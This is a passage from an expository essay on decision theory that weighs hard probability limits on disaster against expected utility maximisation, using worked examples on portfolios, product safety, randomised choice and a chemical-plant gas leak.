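No single penalty imitates the limit on all three menus. The agent's ranking, however, does not depend on the menu. With k = 2, the agent ranks D first, then B, A and C, so it rejects A when it can have B but accepts A when the only alternative is C. A defender of expected utility would call this sensible, since a one in twenty chance of disaster may be worth taking to escape a mediocre result but not to improve slightly on a good one.

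A limit can even select an option that no penalty would. Arzac's example has an investor who divides money between two assets:

| Share in the riskier asset | Expected wealth | Probability of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Two thirds | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| All | 1.12 | 0.75 |

With a limit of 0.60, the investor puts two thirds into the riskier asset. But investing half scores higher than this if the penalty k is above 0.4, and investing everything scores higher if k is below 0.75. Every value of k meets at least one of these conditions, so two thirds is never the best choice. Tossing a coin to choose between the other two portfolios would give the same 0.55 probability of ruin as investing two thirds, and an expected wealth of about 1.0.

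Arzac therefore advises investors who accept the axioms to find the best portfolio for every possible limit instead of fixing one limit in advance. They should then discard the portfolios that no penalty supports and choose among the rest by weighing wealth against ruin. If returns are jointly normal, with averages above the survival level, no portfolios need to be discarded.

Bordley and Pollock suggest another way to build a utility function, for engineers who are more used to targets than to utilities. They interpret the utility of a result as the probability that it will reach an uncertain target, such as the performance a customer will need. If the target is known to be r, results at or above r have a utility of 1 and lower results have a utility of 0. Maximising expected utility is then the same as following Roy's safety-first rule. If the target is equally likely to lie anywhere in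 the range of possible results, utility is a straight line and the agent maximises the expected result. So a utility function can reproduce a value threshold, but not a fixed limit on the probability of falling below it.

### The cost of a hard limit

Screening only removes options, so if the agent's utilities are right, it cannot raise the expected utility of the agent's choice. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares probability limits with models that assign a value to the consequences of a breach. It concludes that limits are "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and that there is little evidence that people apply them with the necessary care.

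Bordley and Pollock object that a limit makes risk overriding on one side and negligible on the other. They imagine two designs for a product. One meets the safety requirements with exactly the required probability, and the other costs a penny more and always meets them. An engineer who minimises cost within the limit will choose the cheaper design, and the company could be liable if someone is injured.

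This objection works against engineers who rank designs by cost alone. It is much weaker against Danielson's form of screening, in which the agent still counts the risk of disaster when ranking the options that pass. If success is worth 0.90 and disaster 0, a design with a 0.01 probability of disaster has an expected utility of 0.891, while the safe one has almost 0.90, so the agent pays the penny. The other half of the objection still applies, because once a design breaks the limit, it makes no difference whether the safety measure that would fix it costs a few dollars or a hundred billion.

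### Can a coin toss make a forbidden option permissible?

With s = 0.01, the agent may not choose A. But it could draw lots and choose A with probability 0.2 and B otherwise. The probability of disaster is then 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which is within the limit, and the expected utility is

0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.818

This is 0.008 more than B offers.

If the draw selects A, the agent faces a 0.05 probability of disaster, which it would have refused before the draw, and it has learned nothing new about A. If it applies the limit again, it refuses A and takes B, so it gains nothing from the lottery. The plan works only if the agent commits itself to the result. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, report a general consensus that an agent should not benefit from randomising if it sees the result before it decides. Some theories allow a benefit if the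 agent commits itself in advance.

On the other hand, the limit is supposed to apply to the total probability of disaster, and the lottery meets it. Suppose a machine behaves like A when the wind is from the north, which has a probability of 0.2, and like B otherwise. The machine has the same probabilities as the lottery, so it also meets the limit. An agent who accepts the machine but refuses the lottery has to explain why it matters whether the wind or a draw decides.

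One explanation is that the agent can still change its mind after a draw but cannot stop the machine when the wind changes. The limit would then apply at the last moment when the agent has a choice. This rule is reasonable, but an agent that follows it may pay to avoid free information, an anomaly that Nau examines in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*.

An agent who maximises expected utility never gains by drawing lots between two options, because the lottery's expected utility is an average of theirs and cannot exceed both. The benefit of drawing lots comes from the limit, since drawing lots does not improve A or B.

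Some other measures of risk can also make randomising look better than any single choice. In an example by Delage and colleagues, a manager scores projects by their expected profit minus a penalty for results below the average. Each project has two equally likely profits. The best single project earns $0.04 million or $1.79 million and scores 0.53. Tossing a fair coin to choose between two projects that each score lower than this scores 0.57. But Delage and colleagues find that, under most measures of risk, randomising has no such advantage when the probabilities are known.

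### Do the axioms entail the rule?

Ekenberg and colleagues question whether the axioms justify expected utility. They rely on Malmnäs (1994), who argues in *Axiomatic justifications of the utility principle* that existing axiom systems do not justify the principle and put only mild constraints on an agent. He also doubts that a formal argument could justify it without being circular or relying on the law of large numbers.

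Odelstad (1995), in *Förväntad nytta i ljuset av alternativa numeriska representationer*, a Swedish article on expected utility, explains the sense in which this is correct. The axioms are about preferences. The theorem shows that if preferences meet them, there is a scale on which a gamble's value is the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by probability. But other scales rank the gambles in the same order, such as the one that replaces every value with its square root. Outcomes worth 1 and 0 keep those values, but an even chance of either rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, which is not their average. An agent whose own sense of value matched this second scale would satisfy every axiom without valuing gambles at their averages.

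Odelstad concludes that the axioms give the principle weak formal support, because a suitable scale always exists, but not strong support, because not every scale is suitable. He adds that Arrow made a similar point in 1951. Arrow did not think this made the theorem less useful, since the usual scale is a particularly convenient way to state the laws of rational behaviour.

The reply to security levels needs only weak support, because changing the scale does not change an agent's choices, and an agent with a fixed limit makes choices that break the axioms on any scale. Malmnäs's argument matters more to an analyst who obtains values in another way, such as by counting lives or turning words like "undesirable" into numbers. The axioms give this analyst no reason to average those numbers or to set a probability limit. The analyst could also apply a curved function to the numbers before averaging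 them.

A supporter of limits therefore has to reject at least one axiom. People who make Allais's choices reject independence, but Bordley and Pollock cite a 1998 review by Peter Fishburn and Irving LaValle, who concluded that continuity is the only axiom an agent can defensibly violate. An agent who violates continuity might think that the slightest chance of disaster is infinitely worse than none. It should then accept only options with no chance of disaster, and in engineering there is often no such option that anyone can afford. This would support a limit of zero but not one of 0.01.

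### When the estimates are unreliable

A limit seems to require less information about rare disasters than a utility function does, because the agent has to know whether a consequence is worse than r, but not how much worse. If a disaster has a probability of 0.001, lowering its utility from −10 to −1,000 reduces expected utility by 0.99, nearly the whole range between 0 and 1 in the opening example. Few agents could say which of these utilities is right.

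The defender can reply that choosing s implicitly involves a similar judgement. An agent that accepts a risk of disaster of up to 0.01 to improve its result from 0.60 to 1 is choosing as if the disaster had a utility of −39. If the agent finds that figure absurd, it has reason to doubt the limit as well.

The limit is also sensitive to small errors in the probability of disaster, which is often the least reliable estimate. Raising that estimate from 0.009 to 0.011 puts an option over a limit of 0.01, but lowers its expected utility by only 0.02 if the disaster reduces utility by 10 units.

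An agent who distrusts an estimate can correct it directly. Suppose that an expert puts the probability of disaster at 0.001, and the agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the expert's model is wrong and the true figure is 0.1. The agent should then use

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109

which is about eleven times the expert's figure. Hansson suggests that the public may make a rough correction of this kind without intending to, because people tend to give small probabilities too much weight, while experts tend to be overconfident. He warns that this is far from reliable and distorts estimates that were accurate to begin with. An agent with a limit needs the correction just as much, since the option passes on the expert's figure and fails on the corrected one.

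### A limit that others can check

An inspector can test whether a factory's probability of an explosion is at most 0.01 without knowing anything about the owner's utilities. Risk analysts often measure harm by the expected number of deaths, and Hansson observes that a figure of this kind that is correct for one person is correct for everyone. This is not true of subjective utilities, so an owner who wants to run a dangerous plant can always claim to value its products very highly. Ekenberg and colleagues add that many managers would welcome a way to state thresholds and use them directly in an evaluation.

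Defenders of expected utility can answer that a public penalty is just as easy to check. A regulator could charge every factory $1 million a year for each 0.001 of annual explosion probability. The inspector would need the same estimate as before and still would not need to know the owner's utilities. Factories with much to gain could take more risk and pay for it, while the others would have a reason to reduce their risk even after it fell below 0.01.

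But the people who live next to the factory may not want its owner to be able to buy a higher risk for them. Hansson describes a case in which a gas leak threatens a chemical plant. A repairman can fix the leak, but would then have a 0.9 probability of dying in an explosion. Releasing the gas instead would expose 10,000 neighbours to a 0.001 probability of death each. An agency that minimises expected deaths would send in the repairman, because that leads to 0.9 expected deaths rather than 10. Hansson thinks that a rational agency could refuse because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights. A limit of 0.01 on any one person's probability of death would forbid sending him and permit releasing the gas.

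A defender of expected utility could count the unfairness as part of the consequence and assign that consequence a lower utility. The agency would then release the gas if it thought sacrificing the repairman was as bad as about nine additional deaths. This makes the trade-off explicit, but nobody outside the agency can check the figure of nine the way an inspector can check a probability.

An expected utility calculation can include the consequences of enforcement. If owners would exploit a flexible rule and inspectors could not stop them, a legislator who maximises expected utility may do best to impose a fixed limit, even though it will sometimes forbid the better option.
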